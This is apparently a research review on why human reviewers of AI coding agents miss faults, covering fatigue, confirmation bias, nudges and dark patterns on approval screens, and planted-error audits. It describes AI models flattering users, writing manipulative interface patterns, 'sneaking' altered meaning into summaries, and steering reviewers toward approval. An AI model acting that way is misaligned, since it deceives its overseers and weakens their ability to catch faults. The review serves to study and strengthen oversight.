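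Judges' choices about when to stop could explain more of the decline. Judges who can guess how long a case will take may avoid starting a long one just before a meal. Favourable rulings take longer, so the last cases before the break would be mostly refusals. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2023) used simulations of this kind to argue that the original study overestimated the effect. Danziger and colleagues had considered a version of this objection and replied that judges did not know the details of upcoming cases when they chose to take a break. The dispute depends partly on how much a judge could tell from signs such as the thickness of a file. Either way, the fall from 65% to nearly zero is a poor estimate of the effect of fatigue. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) objects to the frequent use of the finding as an argument for AI in courts.

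*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. Fresh and tired nurses handled the same kinds of cases. A journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers had access to the data, so they could not choose whichever comparison gave the most striking result.

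In the afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started, and Andersson and colleagues compared the two groups. The first group had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls. The second had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Calls reached both groups in essentially random order. The researchers expected the tired nurses to choose their own most common rating more often and to give more urgent ratings, since sending a caller to a doctor is safer than investigating further. They also compared calls just before and just after breaks.

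The researchers found neither effect. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely with no effect of fatigue as with the predicted effect. They designed the study to detect an effect half as large as one reported earlier among surgeons, so a much smaller effect could still exist.

Time of day is a poor measure of fatigue. When Andersson and colleagues compared ratings by the hour in an earlier set of calls, they saw a pattern that looked like decision fatigue, but different kinds of patients call at different hours. A company that plotted approvals of an agent's requests by the hour would have the same problem, because developers may give agents different work in the evening.

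Other field research reports a decline. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. But accuracy would also fall if analysts left harder companies until last. According to Andersson and colleagues, most studies in this field also did not fix their analysis plans in advance, which makes the Swedish result more convincing.

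The Swedish study measured changes in the nurses' ratings, not how many ratings were wrong. The nurses also had regular breaks, and each call required them to take part in a conversation. People who watch a display for rare signals, or click through dozens of similar prompts, have much less to keep them engaged. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence on vigilance, but it does weaken the claim that a request is more dangerous at four in the afternoon than at ten in the morning just because the reviewer has been making decisions all day.

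### A second reviewer

A reviewer who works alone has nobody to notice what he or she missed. If each of two reviewers catches 40% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people using automated aids make fewer errors with a partner than alone. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation failed to report (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong instructions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

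One explanation is that both members of a crew rely on the same machine and neglect the same instruments. Each may also assume that the other is checking. If the reviewers' misses have a correlation of ρ, and each misses a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each person misses 60% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, a pair catches 52%. If the correlation is 1, the pair catches 40%, the same as one person. Correlated misses would be enough to explain why crews did no better than individuals, even if both members were trying.

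Two developers who read the same agent's summary together resemble these crews. A colleague who reads the code separately, without seeing the summary or the first reviewer's verdict, may make different mistakes. The crew experiment did not test that arrangement, so it is weak evidence against having a second person review code. But it is good reason not to assume that adding a second reviewer will double the protection.

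Reviewers may also lose access to colleagues just when they are busiest. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes this problem for a sailor who monitors cybersecurity alerts on a submarine. The sailor can pass a doubtful alert to a team on shore when the submarine has contact, but must decide without that team when the submarine is deep or has to avoid transmitting. The paper proposes software that estimates the sailor's workload from data such as depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres, and selects which of the AI's explanations the sailor needs to check.

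Conklin and colleagues present a design with no participants, so they measured neither workload nor errors. They call their central claim, that such data predict how well people review, a hypothesis. Their paper still helps in interpreting other evidence. If emergencies both increase workload and cut people off from help, a rise in missed faults during emergencies doesn't show which of the two was responsible. Conklin and colleagues also acknowledge a risk in their design, which is that a busy person may learn to approve whatever alerts remain after the software hides the others. They would therefore keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly require the sailor to review a sample.

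### Looking up the answer

A reviewer without a colleague can still consult documentation or search the web instead of relying on the AI's own account. However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that doing so can make people more confident in wrong answers.

In a study lasting several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave their own estimate, then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

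GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants averaged 74% without the list and 73% with it, so despite their research they did no better than if they had accepted every answer. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in a later group paid $15 for each correct answer. Few people in that group researched for longer than 20 minutes, though they were allowed to.

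The overall score conceals how poor the checking may have been. If participants accepted 90% of the right answers, an assumed figure, then a score of 74% means that they rejected only about 26% of the wrong ones:

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.74

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. A participant might verify three true statements in GPT-4's explanation and become more confident in its conclusion, even though the error was in a fourth. Participants did move towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong, so contrary evidence had some effect on them. The questions were also hard for people without training, and some of the participants' research may have turned up material that would have misled anyone.

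Ten other people answered the same questions by searching the web without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, which suggests that hiding the AI's answer does not make people better researchers. The average is uncertain with so few people, and scores ranged widely. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main study.

But equal accuracy doesn't make the two groups equally useful as reviewers. Suppose a person who is right 73% of the time answers questions independently of an AI that is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 questions with two possible answers, the person would disagree with about 18 of the AI's 25 wrong answers and about 20 of its 75 right ones, and somebody would have to settle those 38 or so disagreements. Someone who saw the AI's answer first and caught 26% of its errors would find six or seven. In practice the independent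 reviewer's advantage would be smaller, because questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too.

Whether looking things up helps reviewers therefore depends on when they do it and what they look for. A developer who reads an agent's claim that a library is secure, then searches for pages that say so, will probably find some. Listing the requirements and writing a test for each before reading the agent's summary should help more. A list of questions from the same AI is no substitute. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested checks would help a non-expert find the truth, and participants in the first group who received the list did slightly worse than those who did not.

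In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question an AI model before deciding whether its answer was right. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These participants were no more accurate overall, but they did better on questions the model got wrong. Participants who overcame a wrong answer often did so by getting the model to contradict itself. This tactic may not work for long, since Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make a model's wrong arguments more consistent.

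### Dependence on the assistant

A reviewer who has colleagues and a search engine may still prefer to ask the AI. This may be partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models endorsed users more often than human judges of the same situations did. Users in that research preferred these models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues, who analysed real conversations with Anthropic's Claude and identified patterns of "disempowerment", in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality. Users still rated those conversations favourably.

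People also seem to be bad at noticing sycophancy. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that used several manipulative tactics. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but they flagged only 4% of the sycophantic ones. They followed the associated recommendations 77% of the time. Because every participant saw manipulative messages, the 77% doesn't show how much the flattery added. Many might have followed the same advice from a neutral chatbot.

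These findings come from settings quite different from code review. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may want support, and no test can prove the advice wrong. A developer has requirements to meet, and sometimes colleagues who will complain if the program breaks. But a developer who asks an agent whether the agent's work is safe to release is also asking for reassurance, and a defect that causes no visible failure gives no sign that the reassurance was false. The research on sycophancy and disempowerment did not measure how many errors reviewers catch or how often they consult a colleague. To find out whether sycophancy weakens review, researchers could give some reviewers an agreeable assistant and others a neutral one, plant errors in the work, and compare the two groups on both measures.

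### How strong the evidence is

The table ranks the levers by how direct the evidence is that they make people miss faults or accept wrong answers. It includes workload for comparison.

| Rank | Lever | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workload | Strong: repeated experiments, though the size of the effect for agents is uncertain |
| 2 | Interrupting another task | Fairly strong: large effects in two experiments, neither with AI agents |
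| 3 | Lack of independent information | Moderate: research after seeing the AI's answer raised confidence in errors, but only ten people worked without it |
| 4 | Deadline pressure | Plausible: haste causes errors in general, but its effect on the review of agents' work is uncertain |
| 5 | Lack of a second reviewer | Weak: a partner using the same automation did not help, and separate review may differ |
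| 6 | Social dependence on the AI | Indirect: findings come mostly from advice and personal conversations |
| 7 | Late hour or many earlier decisions | Doubtful: the most careful large study found no effect |

Social dependence ranks second to last because researchers have hardly studied it among reviewers, and a good experiment could move it well up the list. Andersson and colleagues looked for decision fatigue where it should have been easy to find and did not find it, so it ranks last.

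## How far nudges and dark patterns steer reviewers, and where they come from

The same request can be easier or harder to refuse depending on how the screen presents it. Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission to apply twelve changes to the login code. Eleven are harmless, but the twelfth removes the limit of five failed password attempts, so an attacker could keep guessing. The approval screen could favour approval in at least five ways.

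| Feature | Steering version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Default | "Approve all" is already selected, and pressing Enter confirms it | Nothing is selected |
| Ordering | The removed limit comes last, below the visible part of the list | Changes appear in a fixed order, such as by file name |
| Framing | "Makes sign-in easier for people who mistype" | "Removes the limit of five failed password attempts" |
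| Unequal effort | Approving takes one click, refusing takes a second screen and a written reason | Each takes one click, and giving a reason is optional |
| Repeated asking | After a refusal, the same request returns every few minutes | The request returns only if the change or the case for it is different |

### How the five features work

A default is what happens if the person does nothing. People may keep it because changing it takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because they judge the alternatives against it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites an American example in which automatic enrolment in retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. An agent can set a default just by writing that it will apply its changes unless the developer objects.

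Ordering mostly affects whether a reviewer looks at the fault. A developer who stops reading after six items will miss the removed limit if it comes last. A neutral screen also has to put something first, but it can use an order that does not depend on what the reviewer is likely to reject.

Framing affects whether a reviewer who looks at the fault recognises it. Patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment when doctors give its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although each figure implies the other. The steering description of the twelfth change is also true, since people who mistype their passwords will sign in more easily.

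A difference in effort between approving and refusing affects the reviewer's final decision. A developer may understand that a change is dangerous and still approve it if refusing means filling in a form late in the evening. Researchers call friction that makes a choice harder "sludge".

Repeated asking works because a request can be made again after a refusal, and one approval is enough. If a reviewer independently has a 90% chance of refusing each request, the chance of refusing five in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the change goes through 41% of the time. Someone with a good reason to refuse once will usually refuse again, which makes the real figure lower, but annoyance could raise it.

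### The dispute over effect sizes

Researchers often express the effect of a nudge as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43. An effect of that size puts the average nudged person further in the intended direction than about two-thirds of people who were not nudged.

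Mertens and colleagues found moderate publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe. After they corrected for it, the average effect fell to 0.04 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14).

The correction lowered the estimate for nudges that supply information from 0.25 to 0.00, with strong evidence against any average effect. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it lowered the estimate from 0.58 to 0.12, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.43 and the evidence was inconclusive. The most cited argument against nudges is therefore weakest for some of the features that matter most on an approval screen.

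Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes what the corrected average means. Of the original estimates, 91% were positive. The correction assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, so an average near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire and that most of those results were never published. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot, with hardly any backfiring. The published data fit both accounts. A different method, applied only to the positive results, gives an average of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. But this average leaves out every nudge that backfired, so it overstates the effect a designer should expect from an untested nudge.

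Government trials avoid much of the problem of selective publication, because researchers can obtain the results of every trial. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

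The last column shows what these estimates would mean for a reviewer who catches half of all faulty changes on a neutral screen, if the nudge favours approval and the reviewer's inclination to refuse follows a bell curve.

| Source and kind of average | Effect | Catch rate after the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all nudges | d = 0.43 | 33% |
| Maier and colleagues, all nudges | d = 0.04 | 48% |
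| Maier and colleagues, structure of the choice | d = 0.12 | 45% |
| Replication Index, positive results only | d = 0.37 | 36% |
| DellaVigna and Linos, academic journals | 8.7 points | 41% |
| DellaVigna and Linos, government trials | 1.4 points | 49% |

None of these averages comes from people reviewing an AI system's work. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post on the research blog Data Colada, also objects to the 8.7-point figure because such averages mix invalid tests with results that can't sensibly be combined. An average across settings as different as cafeterias and tax letters is a poor guide to the effect of any particular button.

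Estimates for single features are larger but very uncertain. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58 (interval 0.17 to 1.00) and the effect of added inconvenience at 0.67 (interval 0.14 to 1.19). The second estimate is based on only five results.

The average also matters less if somebody can choose the strongest tactic. According to Replication Index, the model used by Maier and colleagues implies that true effects vary around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If a product team drew ten tactics at random from that distribution and kept the best one, its expected effect would be

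0.04 + 1.54 × 0.3 ≈ 0.50

where 1.54 is the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard bell curve. The team would have to know which tactic was best, and a small test would often pick a lucky one instead. A company that records millions of approvals could measure the differences well. Training that rewards approval can make a similar selection among ways of wording a request. So even if the average nudge does almost nothing, an approval screen or an agent's message that has been through many rounds of selection might steer people considerably.

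### Experiments on dark patterns

Dark patterns often combine several features and influence people more than an ordinary nudge does. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered people a fictitious identity-theft protection plan. Participants thought their own money was at stake and learned the truth afterwards. In slides presented to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those shown a mild dark pattern and 42% of those shown an aggressive one.

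Counting participants who abandoned the experiment as refusals lowers the last two rates to 25% for the mild version and 37% for the aggressive one, which implies that roughly one in eight people in the aggressive condition left. On the scale used for nudges, the adjusted results correspond to a d of about 0.55 and 0.9. Effects that large would reduce the imaginary reviewer's catch rate from 50% to about 29% under the mild version and 18% under the aggressive one.

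A reviewer might be harder to steer than a shopper, since a reviewer's job is to look for problems. Strahilevitz and other colleagues later tested whether having a protective goal helps, in a study described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. More than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake video-streaming site and made six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to choose the most protective settings throughout, and the other half to choose as they normally would. Some people saw a neutral sign-up process, while others saw one that nagged them to reconsider protective choices, made important information less prominent, preselected the less private option, or required extra clicks to protect their data.

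Several of these patterns led people to give up more privacy, including people told to protect it. All four have counterparts on the approval screen for the login code. But participants had little reason to care about an invented account, while a developer may have to repair the damage from a bad approval. The result is therefore good evidence that telling people to be careful doesn't cancel the effect of a screen, but weaker evidence of how much an experienced reviewer would miss.

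### Dark patterns in what models write

A chatbot can steer people through its wording alone. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 models with 660 prompts in six categories:

- Brand bias: favouring the developer's own products.
- User retention: encouraging a sense of friendship with the user.
- Sycophancy: being even slightly dishonest to reinforce what the user believes.
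- Anthropomorphism: presenting the chatbot as a person.
- Harmful generation: producing dangerous content on request.
- Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it.

The researchers wrote example prompts designed to draw out each pattern, then used language models to generate more and checked these. Each of the 14 models answered every prompt once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the targeted pattern, and human experts reviewed samples of these judgements. On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48% of the conversations, with rates for the 14 models ranging from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

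These rates describe models from 2024 and earlier, under prompts meant to elicit dark patterns, so they don't show how often people encountered those patterns even then. Harmful generation differs from the other categories because a model that complies with a dangerous request isn't steering anyone. The judges also had biases, with Gemini finding less brand bias in answers from Gemini models than the other two judges did.

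Sneaking is the category most relevant to a coding agent's summaries, because a summary that alters the meaning of a code change can hide a fault. But Kran and colleagues tested summaries of text that users supplied, and an agent summarising its own work may have learned to summarise differently.

Two newer benchmarks measure other things and don't update the 48% figure. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) pairs safe and unsafe responses in 401 examples across seven kinds of harm, and tests how well six models detect manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) concerns assistants that target a user's particular vulnerabilities. A benchmark could produce a useful rate for reviewers by having agents describe their own faulty changes under ordinary instructions, then scoring whether each description leads the reader towards the fault or away from it.

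### Noticing and resisting

Reviewers might discount steering if they could recognise it, but participants rarely did in an experiment on manipulative chatbots by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Eighty percent flagged none of the scripted dark patterns, and the median flagging rate was 0% in every group.

The researchers built a warning tool called AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside the chat and is separate from the chatbot. They assigned 30 people to each of five groups and counted how often people followed recommendations that came with a dark pattern.

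| Group | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning at the moment of detection, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| The same warning, with a written reply required to continue | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning reduced compliance significantly compared with no warning. Its effect was clearest in a choice between two hotels, where the chatbot praised the more expensive, lower-rated one. Half of the people without a warning chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissable warning. But the dismissable-warning group flagged barely more messages than the group with no warning (4.3% against 3.7%) and did not report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards.

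Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that requiring a reply would work best. The requirement may have annoyed people or used up attention they needed for the decision. But with 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply makes a warning worse.

The fall from 71.7% to 53.7% may also reflect general caution. The tool raised about four false alarms per person, and the compliance rate counts only recommendations that came with a dark pattern, so it would fall in the same way if people had become suspicious of everything. A reviewer this suspicious would refuse more sound changes as well as more faulty ones.

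People can resist manipulation without noticing it, or notice it without resisting, because deciding whether a chatbot is manipulative is a different judgement from deciding which hotel to choose. Someone who has been warned may compare prices and ratings, and so choose well, without ever deciding that the chatbot was manipulative. Someone else may recognise the flattery and still think the suggestion is good. In the same experiment, people noticed the chatbot's claims to human feelings or memories more often than any other pattern (14%), but followed 73.3% of the accompanying recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which people who correctly identified the assistant's steering still often chose the product it promoted.

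Some design features still influence people who have noticed them, because they do not depend on a false belief. If refusing takes four more clicks than approving on the approval screen, a developer who knows this still has to make them to refuse. Removing the extra clicks would therefore protect more people than explaining them. Awareness should help more with framing, since a developer who distrusts the phrase "makes sign-in easier" can open the file and check.

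### The product team, the training or the model

When an approval screen or a message favours approval, the cause may be a decision by the product team, the model's training, or the model's own choice in that situation.

Product teams have long used dark patterns without AI. Kran and colleagues cite a study that found them in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. A team can also use hidden instructions to make a chatbot use dark patterns in conversation. In the experiment with AI Watchdog, the researchers told the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, at ten points to flatter, claim human memories, or use another dark pattern. Human coders confirmed a dark pattern in 88% of the sampled turns with such an instruction and found one in 2% of the turns without. Since the same model wrote both kinds of turn, the instructions account for nearly all of the difference.

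Training explains DarkBench's results better than the private instructions that companies add to their chatbot products. Kran and colleagues had no access to those instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the rates. Models from the same company also had similar rates, which the researchers attribute to shared data and methods, and perhaps to company values. They also describe some models as "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but the rates don't establish that, because a model could learn the preference from text about its developer without anyone intending it.

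A company can also train a model for one trait and get another it didn't intend. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) cites research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable.

The model may even design the screen that reviewers use. *SusBench* (2025) notes that language models can write interface code containing dark patterns that nobody requested, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* describes a study in which ChatGPT added deceptive elements to web pages without warning the user. If a company has a coding agent build its approval page, the agent may preselect "Approve all" because so many web pages in its training data preselect the profitable option. This could happen without anyone on the product team choosing the default, and without the model aiming to influence reviewers.

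Influence can be measured even when its origin is unknown. Frey and Ethayarajh studied over six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. After the release of ChatGPT, the listings came to contain more information that an AI could use to choose between products, with little or no change for human readers. Sellers may have rewritten listings for AI shoppers, copied successful competitors, or changed their wording for unrelated reasons. Frey and Ethayarajh therefore define this kind of influence by its outcome rather than by anyone's intention.

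To assign responsibility, an investigator would have to change one possible cause at a time. The table lists the result to expect from each comparison if there is only one cause.

| Comparison | Product team | Training | Model's choice in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a different model behind the same screen and instructions | Steering stays | Steering changes | Steering changes |
| Run the same model without the product's screen and instructions | Steering disappears | Steering stays | Steering may stay |
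| Compare the model before and after a stage of training | No difference | Steering appears after that stage | Not decisive |
| Make one proposed change more likely to be refused | No difference | A difference only in cases like those in training | Steering increases, even in unfamiliar cases |

A dark pattern may have several causes at once. Suppose a model drafts twenty versions of the approval message, the product team tests them on users, and the company keeps the version with the most approvals. The model may have had no preference among them, and the team may never have discussed steering anyone. The company would still be responsible in a practical sense, because it chose to measure success by approvals when it could have used another measure, such as the share of planted errors that users caught. Design documents and test records would show whether the team knew that the winning version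 hid faults.

### Telling help from steering

A rule against all influence would also forbid screens that help reviewers. Three criteria could separate help from steering: whether the influence would still work if it were disclosed, whether it serves the reviewer's own goal, and whether refusing is as easy as accepting.

The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that people should be able to unmask a nudge, but also suspected that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, disclosure would make bad nudges fail. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. The difference disappeared among studies that also had a group without a nudge, and after some corrections for publication bias. About 88% of the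 effects concerned defaults, and only two of the publications tested nudges in the field. The evidence does not establish that disclosure strengthens nudges, but it gives no sign that disclosure stops defaults from working.

This makes disclosure a poor safeguard on its own. The approval screen could say that the company has preselected "Approve all" to save time, and tired developers would probably still press Enter. Failing the criterion is more informative than passing it. The framing of the twelfth change, for example, would stop working if the agent added that it chose those words to keep the developer from opening the file.

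The reviewer's own goal is a better criterion, but a reviewer may have several. The developer wants to finish tonight and also wants a secure login page, and "Approve all" serves the first goal. One solution is to ask people to state their goals before they see the screen, much as the streaming experiment gave half its participants a goal in advance. If a screen regularly leads people away from a goal they have just stated, it is steering them, whatever its designers intended.

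Equal effort to approve or refuse is the easiest criterion to check, since anyone can count clicks. But applied literally, it would forbid some useful safeguards. Before deleting a database, an agent might require the developer to type the database's name, which makes approving harder than refusing. Most developers would want that extra step for an action they can't undo. A better criterion is that refusing should never be harder than approving.

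| Feature of the screen | Survives disclosure | Serves the goal of catching faults | Refusing is no harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the removed password limit first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires typing a name before a deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preselects "Approve all" | Probably | No | No |
| Calls the removed limit an easier sign-in | No | No | Yes |
| Repeats a refused request unchanged | Probably | No | No |

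The framing example passes the effort criterion, and the preselected approval probably passes the disclosure criterion, so neither criterion can replace asking whether the screen serves the reviewer's goal.

One way to measure this is to compare how often reviewers refuse faulty and sound changes. Suppose that on a neutral screen a reviewer refuses 50% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. A screen that helps the reviewer tell them apart might raise the first figure to 67% and leave the second at 10%. A screen that only pushes towards approval, by the same 0.43 standard deviations on a bell curve, would lower the figures to 33% and 4%. Approval rates alone would not show whether the screen was persuasive or the agent had started writing better code. Mixing planted errors with changes known to be sound would reveal both refusal rates. A push towards approval can still be justified when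 a reviewer refuses so much sound work that little gets finished, so judging it also requires knowing how much worse the reviewer considers a missed fault than a needless refusal.

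## Whether weakened review can be detected and traced to the AI

Suppose a team's reviewers catch fewer faults in June than in March, and someone suspects the coding agent. To confirm the suspicion, the team would have to show that the catch rate really fell, that the agent's behaviour caused the fall, and that the agent behaved that way in order to cause it. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. The team can detect a fall by testing its reviewers. To find the cause, it has to change something about the agent's requests and see whether the catch rate changes too. To show that the agent did it on purpose, the team must also learn what the agent would have done if the reviewer had been more alert or the work less risky.

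### Signs of weak review in ordinary records

Logs do not record the faults that reviewers miss, so nobody can calculate the catch rate from ordinary records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs. Careful reviewers take longer over complicated work, so it is a bad sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if a 400-line change takes no longer to review than a 20-line one. A falling rate of disagreement with the agent may mean that reviewers have started to go along with it. Reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise have probably stopped reviewing, so Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking these requests.

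All of these signs can have innocent explanations. A 400-line change may only rename a variable, which takes seconds to check, while two lines of login code may need an hour. A fast approval can therefore mean that the item was easy, or that the reviewer read the plan that morning or knows this part of the program well. A long review can also be a poor one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF and still made more mistakes.

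Disagreement is ambiguous for a simple arithmetical reason:

share of items refused for a real fault = fault rate × catch rate

If 10% of the agent's changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 40% of those, the reviewer correctly refuses 4% of all changes. If that figure drops to 2%, it is impossible to tell from the log whether a new version of the agent makes half as many mistakes or the reviewer now catches only 20% of the faulty changes.

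Dissanayake and colleagues tested several possible signs of weakened review in their study of silent defects. Time on task was a better guide to success than confidence. The amount of typing and cursor movement did not distinguish success from failure, but pauses did. Participants went without typing for 62% of the time in tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% of the time in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses, so software that counts keystrokes as engagement could rank careful reviewers below careless ones. One person interviewed before the experiment similarly said that a long exchange with an agent can still be mindless if it consists mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever didn't work.

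Comparisons between people can also mislead, so it is safer to compare reviewers with their own usual behaviour. Across all 71 silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes paused less often in successful tasks than in failed ones (147 against 167 pauses per minute). But the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other averaged about seven more pauses per minute in the task where they succeeded. People who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time or run the code more often than others, but the same 16 participants rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the defect.

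### Planted errors at airports

Planted errors remove the ambiguity about the fault rate, because the team knows how many it planted. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it planted one. If it did, the screener inspects the bag's image again with the planted item removed.

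Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how reliable a screener's hit rate is, meaning how much of the variation between screeners' scores reflects real differences and how much reflects luck. Reliability rises with the number of images, n, according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

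reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single image. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a rough indication. This implies that r was only about 0.024, so one catch or miss reveals almost nothing about a screener. Reaching 0.9, the ideal when a score has consequences for somebody's job, took 357 images.

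Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across 1,184 covert tests, screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of detecting the item. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images, so a screener who catches 90% of planted images should not be expected to catch 90% of real threats. Planted errors are more useful for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real faults get through.

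Comparisons between periods can also mislead. The average hit rate at the airport rose over the four years and passed 90%. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have begun to recognise the images, since the airport may have replaced as few as 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. If familiarity can raise scores, a software team whose catch rate on planted errors stays level could be getting worse at finding real ones.

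Hit rates also leave out false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would have a perfect hit rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes, because a bag may or may not contain a threat and the screener may or may not report one. The airport could not supply a useful false-alarm rate, because many of the bags its screeners rejected broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A software team can measure false alarms by including changes it knows to be sound.

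### Planting errors in an agent's work

Anthropic could plant dangerous commands safely because it changed only the text of the prompt. Planting a fault in finished code takes more care because the system has to insert the fault into the copy that the reviewer sees and remove it before anyone uses the code. Otherwise, a planted fault that the reviewer misses becomes a real defect.

Immediate feedback is another hazard. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in planted images may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing. A developer who questions a command and learns that it isn't a test might approve it for the same reason. The system should therefore not reveal whether a command is a test until the developer has made a final decision.

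Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. This would work for reviewers who normally catch nearly everything. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so a rule that sent people on a break after each miss would have stopped most of them at their first test. With reviewers like these, a team has to measure the miss rate over many planted errors. If errors were planted in 2.9% of changes, the airport's rate, a developer who reviews 30 changes a day would need about 115 working days to encounter 100 of them.

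An audit of past decisions can supplement planted errors with real ones. Suppose a second person examines a random sample of changes without seeing the original verdicts and finds 20 faults, six of which the first reviewer had caught. The first reviewer's estimated catch rate is then 30%. The true rate is probably lower, because both people are likely to notice the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones.

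### Why logs do not identify the cause

A team that knows its catch rate has fallen may look in the agent's logs for an explanation. The figures below are invented and cover 200 faulty changes, half of them with long summaries.

| Task | Faults caught, long summary | Faults caught, short summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Easy | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All tasks | 28 of 100 (28%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

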